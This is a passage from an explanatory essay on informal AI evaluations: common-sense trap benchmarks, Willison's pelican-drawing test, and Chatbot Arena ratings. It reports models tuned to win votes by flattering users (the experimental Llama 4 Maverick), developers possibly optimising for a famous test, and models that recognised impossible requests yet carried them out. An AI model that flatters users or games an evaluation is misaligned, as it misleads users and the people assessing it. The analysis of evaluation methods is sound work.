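$SBA$ weights the two errors equally, but many users wouldn't. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card loses very little, while walking to the car wash without the car wastes the trip. A user who cares more about the second error might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1. The paired results are still useful to such users because they show the two error rates separately.

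Prompts that seem to fix the problem can also look less effective in paired tests. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of HOB prompts that it answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction barely changed its accuracy on Active questions and made it apply absent requirements more often, so selectivity fell by 0.044. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.041.

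The same doubt applies to Jo's ten-line prompt, which fixed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's car wash failures. Success on the original question can't show whether the prompt made the model take the car into account or just made it more likely to answer "drive".

Even the grading can go wrong. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. Without that information, it graded all of them correctly.

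### When the right answer is to refuse

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* develops the viral question differently, with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out but that include numbers suggesting a calculation. One asks how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. Another asks how much change a supermarket will give a customer who pays with amusement park tokens.

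A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't then produce a plan or a figure. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best and passed 54.8% of the time. Eight models passed less than 30% of the time.

In many of the failures, the model had recognised the trap. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of its answers, but in another 44.0% it recognised the trap and did the calculation anyway. The paper states that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes answers in which it recognised the trap at once and refused. Including those answers lowers the share to about 62%.

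The researchers then took the cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact alone. For the funnel, the question would be whether an open funnel can hold sand. Between 90% and 97% of the new answers were correct, so the models usually had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. This fits the letter-counting studies, in which a model could contain the right count and still give the wrong one.

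The finding covers only part of the failures. A model whose answer already states that a funnel can't hold sand will naturally confirm it when asked. The researchers didn't repeat the exercise for answers that identified no problem, which made up 59.7% of DeepSeek R1's answers. Some may reflect real ignorance.

Prompting also helped on SaliTrap, where telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was physically possible raised its avoidance rate from 25.9% to 57.4%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark can't show whether the same instruction would make a model reject feasible tasks. This is worth checking because one of Li and colleagues' prompts, which asked models to imagine that a key resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 percentage points more often.

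### One model, first and tenth

Both benchmarks grew out of the car wash question, and four models appear in both. Their rankings are nearly opposite.

| Model | Selectivity on CORE-100 | Trap avoidance on SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 (1st of 10) | 14.4% (10th of 12) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 (2nd) | 23.8% (8th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 (4th) | 44.5% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 (9th) | 41.2% (4th) |

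The most likely reason is that the benchmarks test different things. In CORE-100, the model only has to choose the right one of two options. In SaliTrap, the user asks for a calculation, and the model has to refuse without being shown refusal as an option. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be good at picking the sensible action but too inclined to do what the user asks. In 33.2% of its SaliTrap answers, it noticed the problem and complied anyway.

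To build SaliTrap, the researchers had language models rewrite each request and kept versions that a solver, drawn from a pool of four strong models, got wrong. The low scores therefore show how models do on questions selected to be hard for them, and the paper warns against reading the scores as failure rates in everyday use.

However, this selection doesn't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's low rank, because that model wasn't in the pool. The pool consisted of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the 12 models tested. If anything, the selection should have put those four at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.7 may have had a separate advantage, because it also wrote and judged candidate questions.

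Two careful benchmarks based on the car wash question rank these models differently on common sense, so "common sense" is too broad a description of what the question tests.

### What the average hides

The best defence of these puzzles is that they can reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in an average score. On CORE-100's Active questions, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 92% of the time. It was right 100% of the time on four of the five types of hidden requirement, but only 47% of the time on presence constraints, the type that the car wash question belongs to. Presence constraints made up 16 of the 100 scenarios, so they had little effect on the total.

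Other models had the same weakness. Across all ten, accuracy was 73% on presence constraints and between 92% and 100% on the other types. One scenario asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models recommended driving only 46% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the breakdown by constraint type as exploratory, and 16 scenarios is a small number, but HOB showed the same pattern with different questions and more models.

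The viral question may have roughly indicated which models had the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all ten of Opper's runs in February, Kimi K2.5 passed five and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed none. Their accuracy on CORE-100's presence scenarios was 100%, 96% and 69%, respectively. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and a model can prefer the right answer to the viral question but do badly on similar ones, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

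Some practical tasks also depend on reading individual characters. *SubTokenTest* gives the example of a model navigating a game map made of text, where each character stands for a wall, a box or the player. A model that misreads characters may move the player into a wall, even if it can write an excellent essay about the game. Few people would have thought to test for this if models had counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly.

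## What happens when developers know the test

When the ChatGPT account announced that the app could at last count the r's in "strawberry", OpenAI knew that people would ask it to. Every developer can likewise expect users to try a famous test. The pelican-on-a-bicycle drawing test is the best case for studying what happens when developers know the test, because Willison has run it on most major models since October 2024 and published the drawings.

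### From a joke to a rough guide

Willison chose a pelican partly because he likes pelicans. He was also fairly sure that there was no SVG of one riding a bicycle on the internet, so a model could not have learned to copy it and would have to combine what it had learned about birds, bicycles and drawing in SVG.

Willison said in a June 2025 conference talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, that the test had "started as a joke". He now relied on it because he was losing trust in leaderboards and had counted 30 significant new models in six months. He also argued that the task is hard, because most people can't draw a bicycle from memory and pelicans are the wrong shape to ride one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew one bicycle on top of another to get around the shape problem.

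By then he had about 30 pelican drawings and didn't want to rank them himself. He wrote a script that showed two at a time to GPT-4.1 Mini, a cheap OpenAI model, which picked the better one and gave a reason. After 500 comparisons, which cost 18 cents in total, he turned the wins and losses into a ranking with Elo, the rating system from chess. GPT-4.1 Mini favored the drawings from Google's Gemini Pro models.

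Thirty drawings make only 435 different pairs, so 500 comparisons are enough to rank the drawings. They are much weaker evidence about the models, because each model had only about one drawing in the tournament. A model that happened to produce a bad pelican would lose all its matches because of it.

Willison later wrote that the quality of the pelicans had mostly tracked the models' general usefulness. The drawings from October 2024 were junk, and most later ones were much better. But this correlation is weak evidence for the test, because models were improving at nearly everything during those months. To be useful at a launch, the test has to rank models of the same age correctly.

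The pelican test was already a shaky guide to model quality in November 2025, when the title of "best" model changed hands five times. Willison (2026) rates Gemini 3's pelican the best of the group in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, but adds that most practitioners would call Claude Opus 4.5 the best model for the next couple of months.

### Pelicans in launch videos

On 20 May 2025, Google briefly showed an animation of a pelican on a bicycle in the keynote of Google I/O, its developer conference. According to Willison (2025), Alexander Chen had made it with Gemini's help. It used p5.js, a library for drawing with code, so it wasn't an answer to the SVG prompt. Willison ended his June talk by joking that Google was on to him and he would have to switch to something else.

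Google was less subtle in February 2026, when it advertised Gemini 3.1 Pro's improved SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a limousine. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, gave the team "top marks" for showing what the new model could do that the old one couldn't.

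OpenAI put a pelican in a launch video for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Google then promoted Gemini 4 Carbon with a 3D game in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bicycle.

So the companies know about the test, but their videos are poor evidence that they trained for it, because someone making a video for programmers might choose a joke that programmers recognise.

### Qwen beats Opus 4.7

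On the morning of 16 April 2026, Alibaba and Anthropic both released new models. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (Willison, 2026) compares Alibaba's model with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's latest commercial model. Willison ran Alibaba's model on a MacBook Pro from a 20.9 GB quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save space.

Qwen drew a correctly shaped bicycle frame, while Opus got the frame entirely wrong. Willison ran Opus again at its maximum thinking level, and it got the frame wrong in a different way.

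The result gave him "a little glint of suspicion" that Alibaba had trained for the test, so he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen's flamingo had sunglasses, a bow tie and apparently a cigarette, though the unicycle's spokes were too long. Opus's flamingo was competent but a bit dull. He gave this round to Qwen too, partly because its code included a comment about the sunglasses.

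Willison very much doubted that a 21 GB model was more useful than Opus 4.7, and said that even the test's loose connection to usefulness had been broken. The upset could have been luck, since there were so few drawings, but it wasn't the only one. In July, Willison wrote that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had outclassed GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 at drawing pelicans, although he didn't think it was as capable overall as Fable.

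The flamingo is also a weaker check than it looks, because training on pelicans riding bicycles could plausibly help a model draw a flamingo on a unicycle. Both birds are large and have distinctive beaks, and a unicycle has a saddle, pedals and a spoked wheel, as a bicycle does.

A critic on Hacker News later tried a prompt less like the original, asking the same two models for a sloth on a skateboard. Qwen's sloth was barely recognisable, and Opus's was far better. The critic had earlier reported a similar gap in xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which drew a fairly consistent pelican but a very poor mushroom in a rowboat.

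These are the best anecdotes for the view that some models are specially good at pelicans, but they rest on very few drawings, collected by a critic who was looking for failures. The critic also used Qwen through an online service instead of the compressed copy on Willison's laptop. As the critic acknowledged, even a real gap wouldn't show that developers intended it, because a model could have learned to draw pelicans from the many examples online.

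An anecdote about GLM-5.1 points the other way. After the model drew a very competent pelican in April, a Bluesky user sarcastically suggested that its developer, Z.ai, had trained it for the task, and proposed a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. Z.ai could not reasonably have prepared for that request, but the model produced an animated opossum with the caption "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk". Willison wrote that other models he tried didn't come close.

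### Too many good pelicans

Willison had begun to find the test too basic well before the upset. In November 2025, he introduced a longer prompt in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (Willison, 2025), specifying a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, visibly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correct frame. This version also tests knowledge of birds. All three models he tried missed that this pelican, despite its name, isn't simply brown.

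Willison continued to run the original prompt at each launch. By late 2026, he was writing that Gemini's pelicans had "all been great for a while now". A great pelican from the newest Gemini was therefore little evidence that the model was better than the previous one.

He added a much harder task, which was to use real map data to make a 3D animation of Yonkers, a city just north of New York, standing up as a giant robot and stomping around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. Models that could all draw a decent pelican had different results on this task. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol were worse at turning Yonkers into a robot than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. He ran the models in different companies' coding tools, though, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

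The pelican test had begun to saturate, as several leading models produced drawings too good to rank with any confidence. It still had some use. Mistral Large 3, which scored 9 on Artificial Analysis's index, had drawn what Willison called a "terrible pelican", whereas Mistral Large 4 scored 38 and drew a good one. Not every new model had mastered the test, either. On 23 November 2026, Willison thought the bicycle from GLM-5.4 didn't look as if it would steer.

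In April, Qwen and Opus produced clearly different drawings, so the test wasn't saturated, but the ranking didn't match the models' usefulness. A harder drawing prompt can help when all the pelicans look good, but it won't help if some developers have worked on drawing and others haven't.

### Three explanations for a good pelican

A model might draw a good pelican because its developer trained it on this prompt, because its developer trained it on SVG drawing in general, or because it has greater general capability. The explanations predict different results elsewhere, once one allows for some subjects being harder to draw than others:

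| Explanation | Other animals on other vehicles | Tasks without drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on this prompt | Worse than the pelican, except perhaps for close relatives | No improvement |
| Training on SVG drawing in general | About as good as the pelican | Little improvement |
| Greater general capability | About as good as the pelican | Improvement |

Prompts with other animals and vehicles can reveal that a model was trained on the exact test prompt. But they can't distinguish a model that is good only at SVG drawing from one that is generally capable, because both would draw an otter on a scooter well.

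The explanations can also be true together, and some cases fall between them. Willison suspects Google may have optimised Gemini for any combination of an animal and a vehicle. Such a model would pass a test with otters and scooters but might still draw a steam engine badly.

Tom Gally's collection is useful here because its prompts differ more from the original pelican prompt. Gally ran 30 prompts, including "an octopus operating a pipe organ", on nine leading models (Willison, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro's skill clearly wasn't confined to pelicans, since it drew the best engine when asked for a butterfly inspecting a steam engine. DeepSeek's model drew a floating brown pill with a hint of a chimney.

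### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July 2026, Castillo tested the first explanation properly. He paired each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts with almost the same wording as Willison's.

Seven models drew each combination three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5. Castillo averaged the three ratings to get the drawing's score.

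Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

A model trained on pelicans could still draw cats better, because cats are easier, so the better cat drawings are only weak evidence against the theory that developers train on the test. Bicycles are also hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part, such as a pedal or a piece of the frame, in two thirds of the bicycle drawings.

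Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. In simplified form, the score of a drawing by model $m$ of animal $a$ on vehicle $v$ is

$$\text{score} = L_m + D_{av} + P_m + B_m + C_m + \text{error}$$

$L_m$ is how well the model draws in general, and $D_{av}$ is the difficulty of each of the 48 combinations. $P_m$ applies only if the animal is a pelican, $B_m$ only if the vehicle is a bicycle, and $C_m$ only for a pelican on a bicycle. Training on the famous prompt should make $C_m$ positive, and might raise $P_m$ and $B_m$ too.

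No model had a statistically significant boost on the exact combination. The largest was GLM-5.2's, at 0.35 points ($p = 0.12$). The boosts for pelicans in general were all between −0.11 and +0.14, and none was close to significant. The boosts for bicycles ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The Gemini result had a $p$-value of 0.022, which would normally count as significant. But Castillo estimated 21 effects, three for each model. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be

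$$1 - 0.95^{21} \approx 0.66$$

After a standard correction for multiple tests, the threshold falls to about 0.002, and the Gemini result misses it by a wide margin.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which happened with no other combination, but so did 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings. If the true share for the combination were 90%, all 21 would face right about 11% of the time, so the result could be chance. Other combinations had recurring details too. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

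### What the experiment could have missed

Castillo puts the average uncertainty of the estimated boosts at about 0.6 points either way on a 1-to-5 scale, and writes that the test won't capture a smaller boost. This slightly overstates the test's sensitivity, because with an interval that wide, a true boost of 0.6 would reach significance only about half the time. A true boost would have to be nearly 0.9 for an 80% chance of detection.

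The estimate for the exact combination is the least certain, because each model drew it only three times. Each model drew 24 bicycles, and the $p$-value for Gemini's bicycle boost implies an interval of only about 0.23 points either way. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a broad bicycle boost than against a boost on Willison's prompt, which is what people suspect. Cutting the uncertainty for the exact combination from 0.6 to 0.2 points would take nine times as many drawings. Castillo spent roughly $80, so this would cost about $720.

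The regression has another limitation, which Castillo doesn't list. It compares each model's boost with the average model's, so if all seven companies had trained on the famous prompt to the same extent, the pelican on a bicycle would look like an easier combination and $D_{av}$ would absorb the whole effect. The unadjusted ranking is somewhat reassuring. Pelicans ranked sixth of eight and bicycles fifth of six, so the pair's rank of 42nd of 48 is about what one would expect without special training.

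All the scores also come from one judge, and Castillo didn't check how consistently it scores the same drawing. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, but a general preference for Terra's style would raise the scores of all 48 Terra combinations and largely cancel out. Models often interpreted "plane" as a flat surface, and a second model found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. This probably put planes in last place instead of bicycles.

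Training on SVG in general would raise a model's scores across the whole grid, as greater capability would. Castillo says the experiment can't detect this kind of training, which he considers the more plausible explanation. His evidence makes crude training on the pelican prompt unlikely for seven particular models. The experiment didn't include Grok 4 Fast or the small Qwen model, the subjects of the complaints on Hacker News, so it doesn't show whether those two were unusually good at drawing pelicans.

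### Would a cheating company get caught?

Willison's main argument against cheating, from November 2025, is that it would be easy to expose. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican, he would test it on "all manner of creatures riding all sorts of transportation devices". Much worse results on those would make the cheating obvious.

This is a good reason to doubt that a company would train only on one prompt, since it would risk considerable embarrassment for a better drawing of one bird. It is a weaker reason to doubt moderate training, which 1,008 drawings could have missed. The risk of exposure was even smaller before Castillo's experiment, since Willison (2026) describes his own checks as random spot-checks that were far less diligent. A model trained on many animals and vehicles would pass his test by design.

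He also argued that any training for pelicans clearly wasn't working, because even the best results looked "laughably awful", and he made much the same point in July 2026. But a company can train for something and do it badly, and the argument no longer applies to Gemini, whose pelicans are good. Google is the only company where Willison knows that staff have invested in SVG specifically.

OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin denied the charge, saying "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model and keeping the changes that raise a particular score. The denial covers SVG art as a whole, so if true, it would rule out both kinds of drawing training for OpenAI's models at the time. But it is one employee's statement from 2025, and it can't cover models that OpenAI trained afterwards.

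### Optimisation without cheating

A famous test can lose its value even if nobody tries to cheat. Web pages with drawings of pelicans on bicycles may end up in the training data, a form of contamination. Willison thinks that training on his own collection would backfire because so many of the drawings are bad. That may be true of the early drawings, but his argument becomes less convincing as better ones appear online.

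Developers also have honest reasons to work on SVG. Customers want icons, charts and diagrams, and an embarrassing result on a public test is a reminder that the model draws badly. If a team responds by improving all SVG output, its product gets better, but the pelican test becomes weaker evidence of any ability beyond SVG. The test was originally informative partly because nobody was working on the skill, so progress had to come from other improvements to the model.

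Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect. Suppose engineers have ten equally capable versions, which differ by chance in how well they draw pelicans. If pelican quality follows a normal distribution and they release the version that draws them best, its pelicans will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical version's, even though nobody trained it on pelicans and nothing else about it has improved. Outsiders can't tell whether any company does this, but an engineer who tries the famous prompt before a launch and prefers the version with the nicer drawing would hardly consider it cheating.

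All this is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law applies especially to a viral test because the task never changes. The pelican test also has only one question, whereas benchmarks have so many that improving the answer to one barely changes the score.

### Checking with a prompt nobody has seen

A variant that the developer didn't know about can show whether a good result extends beyond the famous prompt. The tester writes several new prompts, runs them and the original several times on the suspected model A, and does the same with a comparison model B. If $F$ is a model's average score on the famous prompt and $V$ its average on the variants, the suspicious part of A's result is

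$$(F_A - V_A) - (F_B - V_B)$$

Suppose model A scores 4.5 out of 5 for its pelicans and 3.2 for the variants, while model B scores 4.1 and 3.8. B's gap of 0.3 points suggests that the variants are a little harder in general, which leaves 1.0 point of A's 1.3-point gap to explain. Without B's scores, a tester could mistake the difficulty of the variants for cheating by A.

If B's developer trained on pelicans too, the two boosts may cancel out, as they could in Castillo's regression. Testers could reduce this risk by using a model from before October 2024 as B, since nobody could have trained it for a test that didn't exist yet. But those models draw so badly that their pelicans and variants might both score near the bottom of the scale, which would hide differences in difficulty.

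The choice of variants matters as much as their secrecy. If a variant is too close to the original prompt, as the flamingo on a unicycle arguably was, training on pelicans may improve those drawings too. Using both close and distant variants would show how far the skill extends. A model that can draw the flamingo, struggles with the sloth and fails at the steam engine probably has a narrower skill than one that can draw all three.

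A variant only has to be new to the developer when the model is trained, which is why the opossum worked even though its inventor proposed it in public. Once a variant is published, the next model's developer can use it. Willison's flamingo has been public since April 2026 and Castillo's 48 combinations since July. The Yonkers prompt is also public and has already been run on several models.

Even a perfect set of drawing variants would have answered only part of Willison's question in April. It could have shown whether Qwen was unusually good at drawing pelicans. To find out whether Qwen was as useful as Opus 4.7 for writing software, he would have had to give both models programming tasks.

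## Pooling informal comparisons by public vote

Willison ranked his early pelican drawings by showing them two at a time to a language model and turning its choices into ratings. Chatbot Arena also turns pairwise choices into ratings, but the public types the prompts and judges the responses. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Its leaderboard matters a great deal to developers. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

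### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two unnamed models picked by the site. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

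Arena therefore has rules for pairing models and counting votes, but deliberately has none for what to ask or how to judge the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that getting a large crowd to grade answers consistently is difficult, so they ask voters only which of two answers they prefer.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single rating $R$ and assumes that

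$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Beating a strong model raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one. The ratings of two models that never met can still be compared, as long as other matches connect them.

If A leads B by 100 points, the formula gives

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-100/400}} \approx 0.64$$

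So A should win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties. A 200-point lead raises its expected share to 76%, while a 10-point lead gives it only 51.4%. Adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change these percentages, so a rating of 1500 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings.

### What thousands of votes can and can't fix

By January 2024, the site had 243,329 votes from about 90,000 people, or roughly 8,000 for each model. Pooling votes avoids several problems with screenshots. A lucky run counts for one vote among thousands, and the prompts are too varied for developers to do well by preparing for one famous drawing. Voters can't favour a brand if they don't know which model they are reading, so Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that name a model or company. A vote for a slightly clearer email also counts as much as one for a spectacular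 game.

Bias in who votes is harder to correct. The voters are volunteers who came to a website to compare chatbots, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single answer. Their votes are weak evidence of how well a model performs over hours of work.

Voters may also be unable to tell which answer is correct. Someone who asks about tax law because they don't know it can judge little more than which answer sounds better. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes. That is reassuring about the prompts people typed in 2023, but the errors of today's best models may be harder to spot.

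Collecting more votes doesn't help when voters share a taste. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers and 60% of voters like that. Its lead will be

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 70 \text{ points}$$

A million votes would measure those 70 points very precisely, but the other 40% of voters would still be better off with the lower-ranked model. One would expect this from Itzhak and colleagues' experiment with invented users, where the winner depended heavily on who was asking.

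Tastes can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people have come to expect more from models. Arena is a good place to study this because many of its models are fixed versions that the public has judged for months. But its ratings compare models with their rivals, so they can't show on their own whether a model would have satisfied the voters of two years ago.

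### Adjusting for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, addressed users' complaint that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Claude ranked lower than their experience with it suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an attempt to separate an answer's content from its appearance.

The method measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, it compares the two answers using

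$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, because the same 20 tokens matter more when both answers are short. After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS adds them to the rating model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

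Here $\beta$ is a model's strength and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of style feature $k$. The program estimates both from the same votes. Length has its own coefficient, so a model no longer gets credit for votes it would have won through length alone.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is standard deviations, as is usual, a model with a length advantage of one standard deviation would beat an otherwise equal model 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points.

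Some ranks changed a lot:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The users who had complained were at least partly right. Their scattered impressions pointed to a distortion in the leaderboard, despite its very large number of votes.

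The adjustment can also overcorrect, as LMSYS acknowledges. Explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, but the formula attributes the extra votes to length. A randomised experiment could separate the effect of length from that of quality, but LMSYS only had votes on whatever the models happened to write. The formula also doesn't adjust for other features that could sway votes, such as flattery or emoticons.

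### Llama 4's two Mavericks

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, credited an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which was high enough for second place. That version was different from the one people could download.

Meta had partly disclosed this in the entry's name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. But Meta hadn't said that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. When The Verge asked, Meta replied that it was trying out all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise found this reply somewhat evasive.

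LMArena was blunter, saying on 8 April that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to change its policy and added the downloadable version to the site. By 11 April, that version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models above it had been available for some time.

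People could see from the published battles which answers voters had preferred. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a comment on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, one reader called the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad". Another joked that the way to win on LMArena was to start by praising the user, since Maverick almost always did.

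These readers knew which model had written the answers and had probably heard about the scandal, while the voters knew neither. The comments therefore don't prove that the voters chose badly, but they show that a style can win thousands of blind votes and still irritate people who read one example after another.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast, which Willison quotes, that the released model ranked lower because it had not been tuned for the Arena. If that was the only difference between the two versions, tuning for voters raised the model's rank by 30 places. The released model's 32nd place would then understate its quality if some companies had tuned the models ranked above it.

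The episode hurt Llama's reputation, at least among people who follow such news. In a headline, heise accused Meta of cheating, and a commenter on thezvi asked what the point was of advertising a score from a model that users couldn't get. It is hard to say how much of the disappointment with Llama 4 came from the episode, because the released models also struggled with long documents, which people would have noticed without any leaderboard.

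### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the release of Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Companies could see how each variant did with voters, publish the score of the one they released and withhold the rest. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had a stake in the matter because it enters its own models in the Arena.

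As with the pelican drawings, the winner will look better than it is even if the variants are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating $R$ plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error $SE$, the highest of 27 measured ratings will on average be

$$E[\text{best of 27}] \approx R + 2.0 \times SE$$

For example, if a private test has a 95% margin of about 21 points either way, its standard error is about 11 points, and the winner would look more than 20 points better than it is. Four times as many votes would halve that overestimate.

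Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the 1069 and discard the 1052 gets a higher rank from noise.

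The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated companies that test many variants. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage but, inconsistently, about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers set arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

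LMArena's figure is the better estimate of luck alone, but it leaves out real differences between variants, and a company is unlikely to build 27 identical ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The best of 27 would then appear about 22 points above the average variant, and about 18 of those points would be real and would remain after any number of new votes.

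LMArena considers this a good thing, because the Arena has helped a company to find its best model. That defence is reasonable if voters prefer the variant that is more accurate or easier to understand. But if the variants differ mainly in how much they flatter the user, the company has found only the most flattering one, and experimental Maverick makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

### Who gets the votes and the prompts

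Singh and colleagues also examined which companies benefit from the data. Developers learn from each battle what people ask, and the developers of popular closed models see far more battles than others. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The developers of the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the startup Reka's share never exceeded 3.3%.

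LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%, as it understood the paper to claim. The figures differ largely because the two sides define "open" differently. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers publish more than the weights, such as training data and code. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

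To test whether Arena data is useful, the researchers trained models on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would be equally impressed. That objection is fair, but the experiment still makes it plausible that a company can prepare for the Arena by studying its prompts, even though it never knows the next one.

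Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test, for example to three at a time. LMArena accepted neither proposal. It said a policy it had published in March 2024 let any company test as many variants as the site had room for. The researchers had found no academic group that did so, and suspected that only some developers knew they could.

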